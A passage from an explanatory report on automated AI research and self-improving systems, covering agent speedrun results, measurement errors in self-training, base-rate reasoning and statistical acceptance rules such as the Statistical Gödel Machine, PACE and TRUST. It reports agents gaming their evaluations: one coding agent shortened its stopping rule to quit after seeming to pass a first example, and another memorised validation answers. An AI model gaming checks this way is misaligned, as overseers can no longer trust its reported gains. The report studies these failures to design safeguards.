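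METR also explains why a success rate cannot be calculated from these records. The history contains only ideas that worked, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or how much a human guided the agent. Some ideas may have been in the agents' training data. The records also don't show whether an idea works at larger scale, because a trick that works only in small models can set a record. Muon came from this contest and succeeded in large models, but that is little evidence that the other 76 records would hold up there. METR (2026) separately warns that agents may solve many "toy" problems without being able to improve highly optimized frontier algorithms.

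*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports some of the missing failures. The company let two agents work on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best recipe needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent beat the baseline.

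The agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing old ones. When the company had them test each component by leaving it out, removing harmful parts improved the best recipe by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. The agents also rejected some methods too early because they had not retuned ordinary settings such as the learning rate. One rejected method, Soap, later became part of the best recipe.

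Stronger models avoided some of these mistakes. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models and no internet access. A record counted only if the average of eight runs with fixed seeds beat the target loss by a set margin. The starting recipe, which the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps, needed 3,290 to pass this stricter test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reduced that to 2,726, while the best human claim was 2,600.

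The best agents re-tested their whole recipe after adding a change and dropped parts that no longer helped. Kimi K3 removed two components from its earlier record-setting recipe after a new component made them useless. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect thinks methods from this kind of contest may not work in large models.

### Gains in a model that never trained

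Some systems improve by training on their own outputs. The model attempts many problems, a filter selects the attempts that seem correct, and the model trains on those. To test whether the model can then solve problems it couldn't solve before, researchers commonly count a problem as an "expansion" if the model failed on every attempt before training and succeeded at least once afterwards.

In August 2026, Xu, Yan and colleagues checked this measure in *Phantom Gains*. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B for three rounds on the copies' own answers and ran the same evaluations on an untrained copy, with 128 attempts at each problem. Any gain in the untrained copy had to be a measurement error. In one evaluation, the untrained copy failed to solve 25 of 60 questions from the AIME math competition. In another, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once, giving an expansion rate of 0.280 without any training.

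Random sampling alone can produce this effect. If a model solves a problem on 0.5% of its attempts, it has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The problem therefore looks unsolvable in 53% of evaluations, and after any of those, it has a 47% chance of looking newly solved in the next one.

| Model | Expansion rate on AIME |
|---|---|
| Untrained, one comparison | 0.280 |
| Untrained, pooled over 110 comparisons | 0.176 |
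| Trained on its own attempts, selected with the known answers | 0.320 |
| Trained on its own attempts, selected by majority vote (three seeds) | 0.364, 0.167, 0.192 |
| Trained on a stronger model's solutions (three seeds) | 0.545 to 0.667 |

The untrained copy's rate ranged from 0 to 0.364 across comparisons, so all four self-training results could occur without any training. Requiring two successes instead of one would eliminate the seven false expansions, because each rested on a single lucky attempt, but the untrained copy still had a rate of 0.058 under this rule over all 110 comparisons. A control run only once can therefore also mislead researchers.

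Xu and colleagues replaced the measure with a statistical test for each problem, corrected for the number of problems tested. They pooled 11 evaluations of the original model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. When they held out each of these evaluations in turn, the test showed no false gains. On 22 problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, training on a stronger model's solutions produced 8 to 11 improvements per seed, while self-training produced at most two. On the ten problems that the original model never solved, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

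Losses also remained under the controls. On 1,163 math problems of medium difficulty, the two main forms of self-training made the model fail 106 and 88 problems it had solved before. The untrained copy typically failed 8 such problems. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the run with 106 losses, so the average alone would have hidden these losses.

Self-training was more reliable when it used outside information. When attempts were selected using known correct answers, accuracy on these math problems rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points with all three seeds. When they were selected by a majority vote among the model's own answers, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A reinforcement learning version that used the same vote as its reward broke down into endless repetition on AIME with every seed. In one of those runs, monitoring only the model's agreement with itself would have shown improvement.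 Between two updates, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of evaluation answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

These experiments involved about 270 updates to one 8-billion-parameter model. Longer training or a different model could give better results, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that self-training can never reach new problems.

### The same procedure with new seeds

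*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) studied a program that detects fake medical images. Over 20 rounds, with its weights fixed, the program examines its mistakes, writes notes and image-analysis tools for itself, and keeps those that pass a test on separate images. The study tried 49 configurations of this procedure, and the best single run scored 87.0% on the main test set, compared with 79.5% for the unmodified program.

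With two new seeds, which gave the program different images to learn from, the winning configuration scored 76.5% and 74.5%. Its three-run average was 79.3%, about the same as without self-improvement. Even that average is too high, because it includes the run that made the configuration look best; the two new runs alone averaged 75.5%. Another configuration, which combined three separate analyses of the errors, scored 86.5% and then 81.5%. Chen and Feng consider this a real improvement, but the main test set has only 200 images and a margin of error of about 5 points.

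An unreliable procedure can still produce a better system. Chen and Feng also tested the system from the 87.0% run on 2,000 new images, where it scored 85.4% against 76.5% for the original. The margin of error was 1.6 points, so that system was better. The failed replication shows that running the procedure again may not produce another system as good. Someone deciding whether to adopt one finished system needs results on new images, and someone who plans to use the procedure repeatedly also needs results from several seeds.

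### Agent-found methods on production models

Laboratories have published few tests of agent-found methods on their own large models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) includes one that failed. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. Their score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(S − W) / (C − W)

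where W is the weak model's performance, C is the best performance the strong model could reach, and S is its performance after training on the weak model's answers. On small open models, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Anthropic then tested the methods on other tasks. The best one, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made coding worse. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one method and scored it in a simple way, so it could have missed a modest gain. Anthropic also suggests that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with.

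A later Anthropic study had better results. Claude searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of undesirable behavior, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had used. In August 2026, Anthropic also reported a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

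In the Opus trial, the agent experimented on the large model itself, so its method did not have to carry over from a small one. Few teams can do that for pretraining, where each experiment may take weeks, but this method needed only about 2,000 training examples. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the accepted methods may have damaged abilities it did not measure.

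## How likely is a promising candidate to be a real improvement?

A candidate that passes a test may be a real improvement or a useless change that passed by chance. Which is more likely depends on both the test and how common real improvements are among the candidates. When real improvements are rare, even a fairly strict test can pass more useless changes than real improvements.

### From a base rate to a probability

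Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, and 100 of them are real improvements. Its test passes 80% of real improvements (its power), so 80 of those 100 pass. It also passes 5% of useless changes (its false-positive rate), so 45 of the other 900 pass. Of the 125 changes that pass, 80 are real improvements, or 64%.

The general formula starts from the prior, p, which is the share of real improvements among the candidates before testing. If the false-positive rate is α, the probability that a candidate is real once it has passed is

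power · p / (power · p + α · (1 − p))

Ioannidis (2005) used this reasoning in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* to argue that in many fields a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right.

The calculation is easier with odds, p/(1 − p). Passing the test multiplies the odds by power/α, which is 16 here. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a pass raises them to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. A pass also raises a prior of 30% to 87% and a prior of 3% to 33%.

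A pass is weaker evidence of a real improvement when power is low. At 20% power, it multiplies the odds that the improvement is real by only 4, which raises a 10% prior to 31%. The measured gain is also less reliable, because a small improvement then passes mainly when noise exaggerates it. With normally distributed noise, real improvements that pass appear about 1.1 times their true size at 80% power, but 2.7 times at 20%.

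The 64% is an average over all the candidates that pass. A candidate that only just clears the threshold has about a 23% chance of being a real improvement, while one with a much larger gain has a chance above 64%.

Some studies of AI agents use a much looser test. *Rehearse* (2026), which tests whether agents can predict which code changes will help, counts a change as a success if it beats the current baseline by any amount. Where results are noisy, a useless change beats the baseline about half the time. Even if every real improvement passed such a test, a pass would only double the odds that a change is a real improvement, raising a 10% prior probability to 18%.

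The formula also treats every change as either real or useless. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces this simplification to the way doctors interpret diagnostic tests. Actual gains vary in size, so a prior applies only to a stated threshold for what counts as real.

### How much a repeat test adds

A second test multiplies the odds by 16 again if it is independent of the first, meaning that a useless candidate that passed the first test by luck is no more likely than any other useless candidate to pass the second.

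| Prior | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% | 89% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 87% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Each test also rejects a fifth of the real improvements that reach it, so 64% of them survive two tests and 51% survive three.

The probability that a candidate is a real improvement depends on its failed tests as well as its passes. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to candidates that pass at least r of n tests. With prior odds of 1 to 10 and ten tests, the probability that the candidate is a real improvement is 90% if it passes at least three, but only 20% if it passes at least one. An agent that re-runs a candidate until it passes therefore learns very little about whether the improvement is real.

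Psychology provides a rough real-world example of this sequence. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on whether 44 published findings would replicate, then used the market prices to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true at each stage. The median estimate was 8.8% before the first study, 56% after publication, 98% after a successful replication and 6.3% after a failed one.

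These numbers come from the same kind of formula, so they do not independently confirm it. The traders were also too optimistic. Their average price implied that 55% of the findings would replicate, but only 16 of the 41 completed replications (39%) did.

### Tests that share a flaw

Repeat tests in machine learning are often not independent. A team may retrain a candidate with a new seed but compare it with the same baseline run. If that baseline run was unlucky, the candidate looks good both times. With equal noise in every run, a useless candidate that passed the first test has about a 24% chance of passing the second, instead of 5%. The second pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is a real improvement by about 3.5 instead of 16, so the probability rises from 64% to 86% instead of 96.6%.

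New baseline runs solve that problem, but they do not help if the baseline has a bad learning rate or a precision bug. Suppose such a flaw makes a share u of all candidates pass every test, whether or not they are real. A useless candidate then passes n tests with probability

u + (1 − u) · αⁿ

and for a real improvement, power replaces α. With a 10% prior, the results are:

| Tests passed | No shared flaw | Flaw affects 1% of candidates | Flaw affects 10% |
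|---|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 60% | 39% |
| Two | 96.6% | 85% | 42% |
| Three | 99.8% | 85% | 38% |

In either flawed case, the third test does not raise the probability that a passing candidate is a real improvement. It lowers that probability when the flaw affects 10% of candidates, because some real improvements fail by chance while the candidates that benefit from the flaw always pass.

A second test helps much more if it doesn't share the first test's flaw. If the flaw affects 10% of candidates, passing a second test in the same setup raises the probability that a candidate is a real improvement from 39% to 42%. Passing one instead in another codebase with a properly tuned baseline, where the flaw is absent, raises it to 91%.

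More seeds and larger test sets cannot overcome a shared flaw either. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that the model of bias used by Ioannidis leaves even large collections of studies with only modest evidential value. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same title, gave the limit as

1 − u/(R + u)

where R is the prior odds. With a 10% prior, this is 92% if u is 1%, and 53% if u is 10%. Both sides have a point. The limit holds as long as every test has the same flaw, but a test designed to remove the flaw has its own, smaller u and can go well beyond it.

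Tests can also share a flaw when they all use the same model size. Even if HybridNorm had passed many tests at 1.2 billion weights, the results would have been little evidence of whether it would train at 3 billion.

Microsoft had a similar problem when it tested changes to its search engine, Bing, on users. Its system assigned the same groups of users to one experiment after another. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) found in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that the effects of one experiment could persist in those users for about three weeks and distort the next. After a bug gave some users a very bad experience, their groups had not fully recovered three months later. The remedy was to assign users at random again for each experiment.

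### How mistakes add up

Even if each change has a 96.6% chance of being a real improvement, a system that adopts 100 of them will, on average, adopt about three that are not. The chance that all 100 are real is 0.966¹⁰⁰, or about 3%.

| Independent tests each change passed | Expected mistakes among 100 | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | Almost zero |
| Two | 3.4 | 3% |
| Three | 0.2 | 80% |

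These figures assume a 10% prior throughout, and the chance of no mistakes also assumes that mistakes are independent. If several changes benefited from the same weak baseline, they may all be mistakes. Runs of changes with no mistakes would then be more common, but mistakes would also come in larger groups.

Most of these mistakes would probably do little damage to the score the system tests. A change that lowers the score by as much as a typical real improvement raises it would pass a single test only about once in 50,000 tries. But a change that damages some other ability without affecting this score passes 5% of the time, like any other useless change.

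Companies have also been slow to notice harmful changes they did not test. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes how Office Online replaced a yes/no rating with five stars and lost over 80% of its responses. Microsoft took eight months to detect the problem, analyze it and replace the new version.

### Which prior should a self-improving system use?

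The success rate of published methods is a poor guide to that of a system's raw proposals, because published methods have already passed their inventors' tests. In the 2021 audit of Transformer modifications, about 20% of the variants clearly beat the baseline on loss. If passing the inventors' tests had multiplied the odds that an idea was a real improvement by 16, only 1.5% of the untested ideas would have been real improvements. If it had multiplied the odds by 4, the share would have been 5.9%. This calculation is rough, because the inventors and the auditors may have tested the same change in different setups.

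Auditors also tend to choose famous or suspect methods, which further skews the success rates they find. Ioannidis makes a related point that in research generally, a positive result is less likely to be true when researchers are less selective about which hypotheses they test.

An agent's log of accepted changes is closer to what a self-improving system needs, but the acceptance rate is not the prior either, because it includes lucky passes and leaves out real improvements that failed. Ron Kohavi, who has helped run experiments at several large software companies, gives a correction in a note on *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022). If w is the share of candidates that pass, then

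p = (w − α) / (power − α)

If a test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and 10% of candidates pass, then about 6.7% of candidates are real improvements. In Autoresearch, only 20 of 700 candidates passed, or 2.9%. A 5% false-positive rate would produce more passes than that even if no candidate were a real improvement, so Autoresearch's rate must have been lower. If it was 1%, with the same power, about 2.4% of the candidates were real improvements.

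Other agent records are harder to convert into a success rate. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that a final "annealing" phase of training improved results in 5 of 119 attempts (4%), but the agents handled this step particularly badly. In *AutoRL* (2026), agents made about 131 proposals for improving a reinforcement learning run and adopted 20 (15%). They chose these after discussion and later withdrew some of them, so adoption does not prove that a change worked.

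None of these records measures the prior directly. For raw proposals to improve a well-tuned system, 3% to 10% seems a reasonable planning range, and assuming 30% would require evidence from the system's own confirmed results.

Candidates from a more capable proposer might be more likely to be real improvements, partly because the proposer can discard bad ideas before testing them. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks. Five models then predicted the effect of each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the 269 changes that could be analyzed, although its predictions explained only half of the variation in outcomes.

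If a model were right 82% of the time about both good and bad ideas, a favorable prediction would multiply the odds that an idea is good by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, raising a 10% prior to 34% before any training run. The real benefit is probably smaller. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse, and those may be easier to recognize. They also chose starting programs from the middle of public leaderboards, which left plenty of room for improvement. A proposer that already uses its judgment to choose ideas also gains less from applying the same judgment again.

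Each success can also make the next one harder to find, because the next candidate has to beat a better incumbent. If the prior fell from 10% to 2.4%, a filter that multiplies the odds by 4.6 would only bring the probability back to about 10%. Whether the prior rises or falls over time depends on whether the proposer improves faster than the remaining opportunities shrink, so a system would have to keep measuring the prior.

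### Success rates of product experiments

Large software companies have much longer records of testing proposed changes. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the existing version of a product and others the new one, then compares a measure such as sales or return visits. Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates from several companies in their 2022 paper and applied the same formula to them:

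| Company or product | Success rate | Chance that a pass is real, 80% power | Same, 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 85.0% | 58.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 78.0% | 47.1% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 73.6% | 41.0% |

The 10% row gives 78% instead of 64% because Kohavi and colleagues use a false-positive rate of 2.5%. They test for differences in either direction at the 5% level, and only half of the false positives look like improvements.

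The success rates are approximate, and the companies did not all count success in the same way. The Netflix figure comes from a book's statement that the company considers 90% of what it tries to be wrong. According to another book, about 10% of some 12,000 experiments at Google in 2009 led to business changes, which is not quite the same as a 10% success rate.

In a 2009 paper, Kohavi and colleagues, who ran the experiments at Microsoft, estimated that about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were designed to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it worse. All of these ideas had passed internal review. The success rate may be low because teams tested mainly the ideas they were unsure about, but Amazon commonly tested every new feature and its success rate was also below 50%.

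People were also bad at predicting which ideas would work. Microsoft offered a shirt to anyone who could predict at least six of eight test results, with three possible answers for each. More than 200 people responded and nobody won. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, slightly below the 2.7 expected from random guessing, though the organizers may have chosen surprising examples.

According to Bing's own account, less than a third of ideas succeed at Microsoft, and a smaller share succeed in a highly optimized product like Bing. This gap fits the idea that the better a product already is, the harder it is to improve. The products differ in other ways too, so optimization may not explain the whole gap.

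A low success rate can still produce steady progress. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 250 experiments at Airbnb search raised the share of users who made a booking by a total of 6% over a year and a half. The average successful experiment contributed 0.3%. An 8% success rate would mean about 20 successes, and 20 gains of 0.3% add up to the 6% total.

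In the same paper, Kohavi and colleagues re-tested an implausible claim that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55%, which came from a study with 919 website visits. They ran three independent replications, each on a website with about 2 million users or more, and measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. They also tested a second rounded design on two of the sites, but did not count those results as further replications because they were not independent.

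Data from actual tests also broadly support the formula. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analyzed 2,766 website experiments and estimated that about 70% of the effects tested were zero and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. With 30% real effects and 80% power, the formula gives 13%, so the typical power was probably lower than 80%.

In some ways, these companies have an easier problem than a system that changes its own training. They test a change on the product and the kind of users it is meant for, so the gain does not have to carry over from a small model to a large one. The baseline is the live product, which the company has a strong incentive to maintain well. A popular site can include millions of users in one experiment, while a developer may be able to afford only one or two large training runs.

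The harm from a mistake also differs. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) cites research showing that companies should sometimes accept weaker evidence, because a few ideas may bring very large gains, and other research favoring stricter tests where false discoveries are harmful. A useless button usually affects one page, but a mistake in a training recipe can affect every later model built with it and every later experiment that uses it as the baseline.

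Product teams also face misleading measures. When a bug made Bing's search results very poor, searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. The measured gains were real and would probably have appeared in a repeat test, but the product was worse.

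## Which acceptance rules keep bad changes out?

An acceptance rule can keep out nearly all useless and harmful changes if it tests each candidate on fresh items and requires more evidence as the number of attempts grows. Such rules also reject many real improvements, especially small ones. Their guarantees apply only to the score measured and the conditions tested.

### Adopting whatever scores higher

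The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, adopts any candidate that beats the incumbent on a validation set, which is a set of test items kept out of training. Suppose the set has 40 items, and the incumbent and an equally good candidate get different results on four of them. The candidate does better on at least three of those four by luck 31% of the time, so 30 such candidates would produce about nine false acceptances.

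*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested greedy acceptance on small language models that revised their own instructions for solving school math problems. It used 40 problems for validation and another 120 to check the outcome. When no large improvement was available, the models adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on the other 120 problems. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points, while the largest model's ended unchanged.

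*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a harmful change that was accepted. An agent that writes programs changed its stopping rule so that it would finish once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell, and the average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%. If a change is equally likely to raise or lower a score, at least four of six changed scores will rise 34% of the time. On 300 other problems, the average fell from 75.07% to 67.00%.

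A larger validation set reduces this noise, but reusing the same items causes a separate problem. If the system uses its results on those items to design the next candidate, its changes gradually fit those particular items. In a stress test by Gao and colleagues, an agent designed and tested its changes on the same 20 questions. After ten rounds, its validation score had risen by 24.44 points on average, while its score on 100 other questions had fallen by 2.15 points.

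One accepted change stored a validation question about a Lady Gaga album together with the correct answer. The agent then got that question right, but the word "album" in a new question about a South Korean band triggered the same memory. The memory changed how the agent chose its source passages, and the agent dropped one it needed. On the test questions, this change made 13 results worse and none better.

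*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of false acceptance: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and using results from the test items to design candidates. Using new test items in every round removes only the third cause.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are rarely feasible for trained models. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a paper from October 2025 that they later revised, replace the proof with a statistical certificate, a test result that would be unlikely if the candidate were no better than the incumbent. Each attempt has five steps:

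1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the score and the test.
3. It reserves an error level for this attempt before seeing any results.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn items and adopts the candidate only if it passes.
5. It counts the error level as spent, even if the candidate failed.

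The error levels come out of one error budget, δ, which covers every attempt the system will ever make. Let U be the expected score, sₖ the incumbent at attempt k and cₖ the candidate. A change is bad if U(cₖ) ≤ U(sₖ), so changes with no effect count as bad too. Suppose that, whatever happened earlier, attempt k accepts a bad candidate with probability at most αₖ, and that α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ. Then

P(the system ever adopts a bad change) ≤ δ

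The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. This bound holds even if the attempts are not independent, so the system can use everything it has learned to design the next candidate. If the score's definition stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change raises the true score.

One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). With a budget of 5%, the first three levels are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the tenth is 0.045%. However many attempts the system makes, the levels never add up to more than 5%.

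A system that rejects everything also satisfies the theorem, so Wu and colleagues measured progress as well as errors. In their main simulation, a program adjusted how finely it divided 36 curves to calculate the areas under them. Its score was the share of areas it calculated accurately enough. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each rule.

| Acceptance rule | Trajectories with a bad change | Final score | Paired tests per trajectory |
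|---|---|---|---|
| Brief screening on eight items | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Under brief screening, every trajectory included at least one bad change that lowered the score. Even so, the final score was less than two points lower, probably because the program could correct a bad step later. Preventing the errors took about nine times as many tests. The shared budget had no advantage here over a separate 5% test for each candidate. When the program had to be ten times as accurate, all three rules that allowed changes reached 60.96% without any bad change, so the extra testing did not improve the result.

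Wu and colleagues also tested two candidate changes to a real image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, gained 11.9 points on 25,000 randomly drawn images, and the rule adopted it. The second led by 0.43 points on the development images, so greedy acceptance would have adopted it. In the confirmation test, only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the incumbent was right on 405, and the rule rejected the candidate. It was only 0.04 points ahead in a final check on other images, so rejecting it gave up almost no accuracy. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computation, compared with about four hours for all the training.

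### How many items does a certificate need?

For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is always sufficient for a simple certificate based on Hoeffding's inequality:

n = (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true gain, α is the error level and β is the chance of missing the gain, so the power is 1 − β. For a gain of 0.01 with 5% error and 80% power, the square roots are 1.73 and 1.27. The square of their sum is about 9, and multiplying it by 2/0.01² = 20,000 gives about 180,000 paired observations.

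Under the schedule above, α is 0.05/110 at the tenth attempt, which raises the first square root to 2.77 and n to about 327,000. At the hundredth attempt, n is about 454,000. The required n grows slowly with the number of attempts because it depends on the logarithm of α, but halving the gain quadruples n.

The requirement is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two versions could differ by a full point on every item. In practice, they often agree on most items. Suppose they differ on one item in ten and the gain is 0.01. The candidate alone is then right on 5.5% of items, and the incumbent alone on 4.5%. An exact paired test ignores the items on which they agree. If the candidate wins W of the remaining items and loses L, the p-value is the chance of at least W heads in W + L tosses of a fair coin. The variance of the difference is about 0.1 instead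 of the worst-case 1, so

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² · 0.1/0.01² ≈ 6,200

The versions would differ on about 620 of those items, and the candidate would typically win 341 and lose 279.

| Test for a gain of 0.01 with 80% power | One test at the 5% level | Tenth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 180,000 | 327,000 |
| Paired, versions differ on 10% of items | 6,200 | 17,300 |
| Paired, versions differ on 3% of items | 1,800 | 5,200 |

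The last row is realistic for a small adjustment. In the image classifier's second attempt, the two versions differed on 3.2% of images.

These numbers apply to adopting one finished system. When the proposed change is a training method for repeated use, each paired observation is a pair of training runs, as Wu and colleagues point out. In one of their early experiments, 25 such pairs showed an average gain of 2.35 points in image recognition, but the certificate's lower limit for the true gain was −79.66 points. In the revised paper, they no longer count that gain as certified. With so few runs, a t-test is more practical, though it assumes that the noise is roughly normal.

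### Betting on each candidate

PACE uses a betting test that can stop early. It starts each candidate with a capital of 1. Whenever the candidate and the incumbent differ on an item, it multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the candidate wins and by 0.5 if the candidate loses. It adopts the candidate if the capital reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. That limit holds even if the system checks the result after every item.

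ZayxShawn gave the models a harmful instruction that they could remove for a large gain. In every run, PACE adopted that removal and no other change. Greedy acceptance adopted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes did not help.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates could still produce ten false acceptances. The large bets also make PACE insensitive to small gains. A candidate's capital reaches 20 fastest with eight wins and no losses, which on 40 items is a measured gain of 20 points. A candidate that wins 55% of the differing items, as in the example above, will typically lose most of its capital in a long test, because one win and one loss together reduce the capital by 25%. With bets of 10% instead of 50%, its capital would typically reach 20 after about 600 differing items, or 6,000 items in total, which is close to the number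 the paired test needs.

### TRUST and the share of bad changes

A lifetime error budget treats one bad change among 100 adoptions as a failure. TRUST, the rule that Gao and colleagues propose, instead limits the expected share of bad changes among those adopted:

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)]

The false evolution rate (FER) is based on R, the number of adopted changes, and F, the number of those changes that lower the true score by at least a tolerance ε. Under the paper's assumptions, FER stays at or below a chosen limit q.

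TRUST also uses a betting test, but its error level rises with each adopted change. With q = 0.30, 30 rounds and an equal share of the budget for each round, the level is 1% × (R + 1), where R is the number of changes adopted so far. The first change must therefore raise the capital to 100, while after four adoptions 20 is enough. The rule can be more lenient later because one mistake is then a smaller share of all adopted changes. A language model assigns more of the budget to candidates that look promising before the test, and the guarantee holds even if it judges them badly.

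Gao and colleagues compared five acceptance rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models. The system kept the models' weights fixed and changed only the harness around them, which includes instructions, memory and the choice of source material. Each run had 30 rounds, and each round drew 40 items from a pool of 200. The results below are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

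| Acceptance rule | Final gain (points) | Adopted changes that did not help | Improving candidates adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.64 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.77 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | No changes adopted | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST adopted far fewer bad changes than greedy acceptance, but its final gain was only 1.2 points higher. If the runs are independent, that is about 1.3 standard errors, so the difference could be luck. Greedy acceptance also finished ahead in two of the six comparisons. TRUST's 2.4-point lead over PACE is more convincing, at about 2.6 standard errors. All runs started with planted weaknesses, such as an instruction to answer with the first title on the page, so a few large repairs could produce much of the gain. A well-tuned system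 would need fewer repairs of that size.

The Statistical Gödel Machine's poor results come largely from applying worst-case tests to only 40 items. At the first round's error level, the Hoeffding test accepts a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds 32 points, and by the tenth round the threshold is 47 points. Gao and colleagues did not try the Statistical Gödel Machine with a betting test, which would probably have accepted more candidates.

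TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its measured results. With the settings in these experiments (q = 0.30 and ε = 0.10), the guarantee allows an average of three in ten adopted changes to lower the score by ten points or more, and it doesn't limit smaller losses. The measured 2.78% includes every adopted change that failed to raise the test score.

TRUST's guarantee also depends on later candidates having only a small advantage on reused items, which can make them look better because those items helped to shape them. With the chosen setting, a candidate that really loses ten points must still appear to lose at least eight, on average, on reused items. Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating from data how large an advantage to allow for. In their stress test, validation and test gains were almost 27 points apart after ten rounds. That gap built up over several changes and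 on a much smaller set of items, so it does not directly contradict the assumption in the main experiments, but it shows how badly the assumption could fail when a system can memorize answers.

### Reusing test items safely

Sun and colleagues avoid this assumption by restricting feedback. Their rule, REUSE, tests every candidate on the same fixed items but reveals to the system only which candidate, if any, was adopted. Because scores and individual results stay hidden, the items can influence later candidates only through the history of these decisions. The number of possible histories is limited, and REUSE divides its error budget among all of them.

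For example, suppose the system proposes one candidate per round and has adopted two changes before round ten. Those two adoptions could fall in any of 36 pairs of rounds. With a total error budget of 5%, the error level for the next acceptance test is about one in two million. If the two versions' results differ on one item in ten, detecting a gain of 0.01 with 80% power then takes about 33,000 items. The same items can serve all ten rounds, whereas ten attempts with fresh items under the Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule would need about 139,000 in total.

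In an experiment with 200 rounds of changes to a program that classifies forest types, REUSE made no false acceptances, while other rules had false acceptance shares of up to 20.7%. Its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. The system needs separate development data to learn from its mistakes, and the guarantee fails if detailed test results leak back to it.

### SEA and Safe Harness

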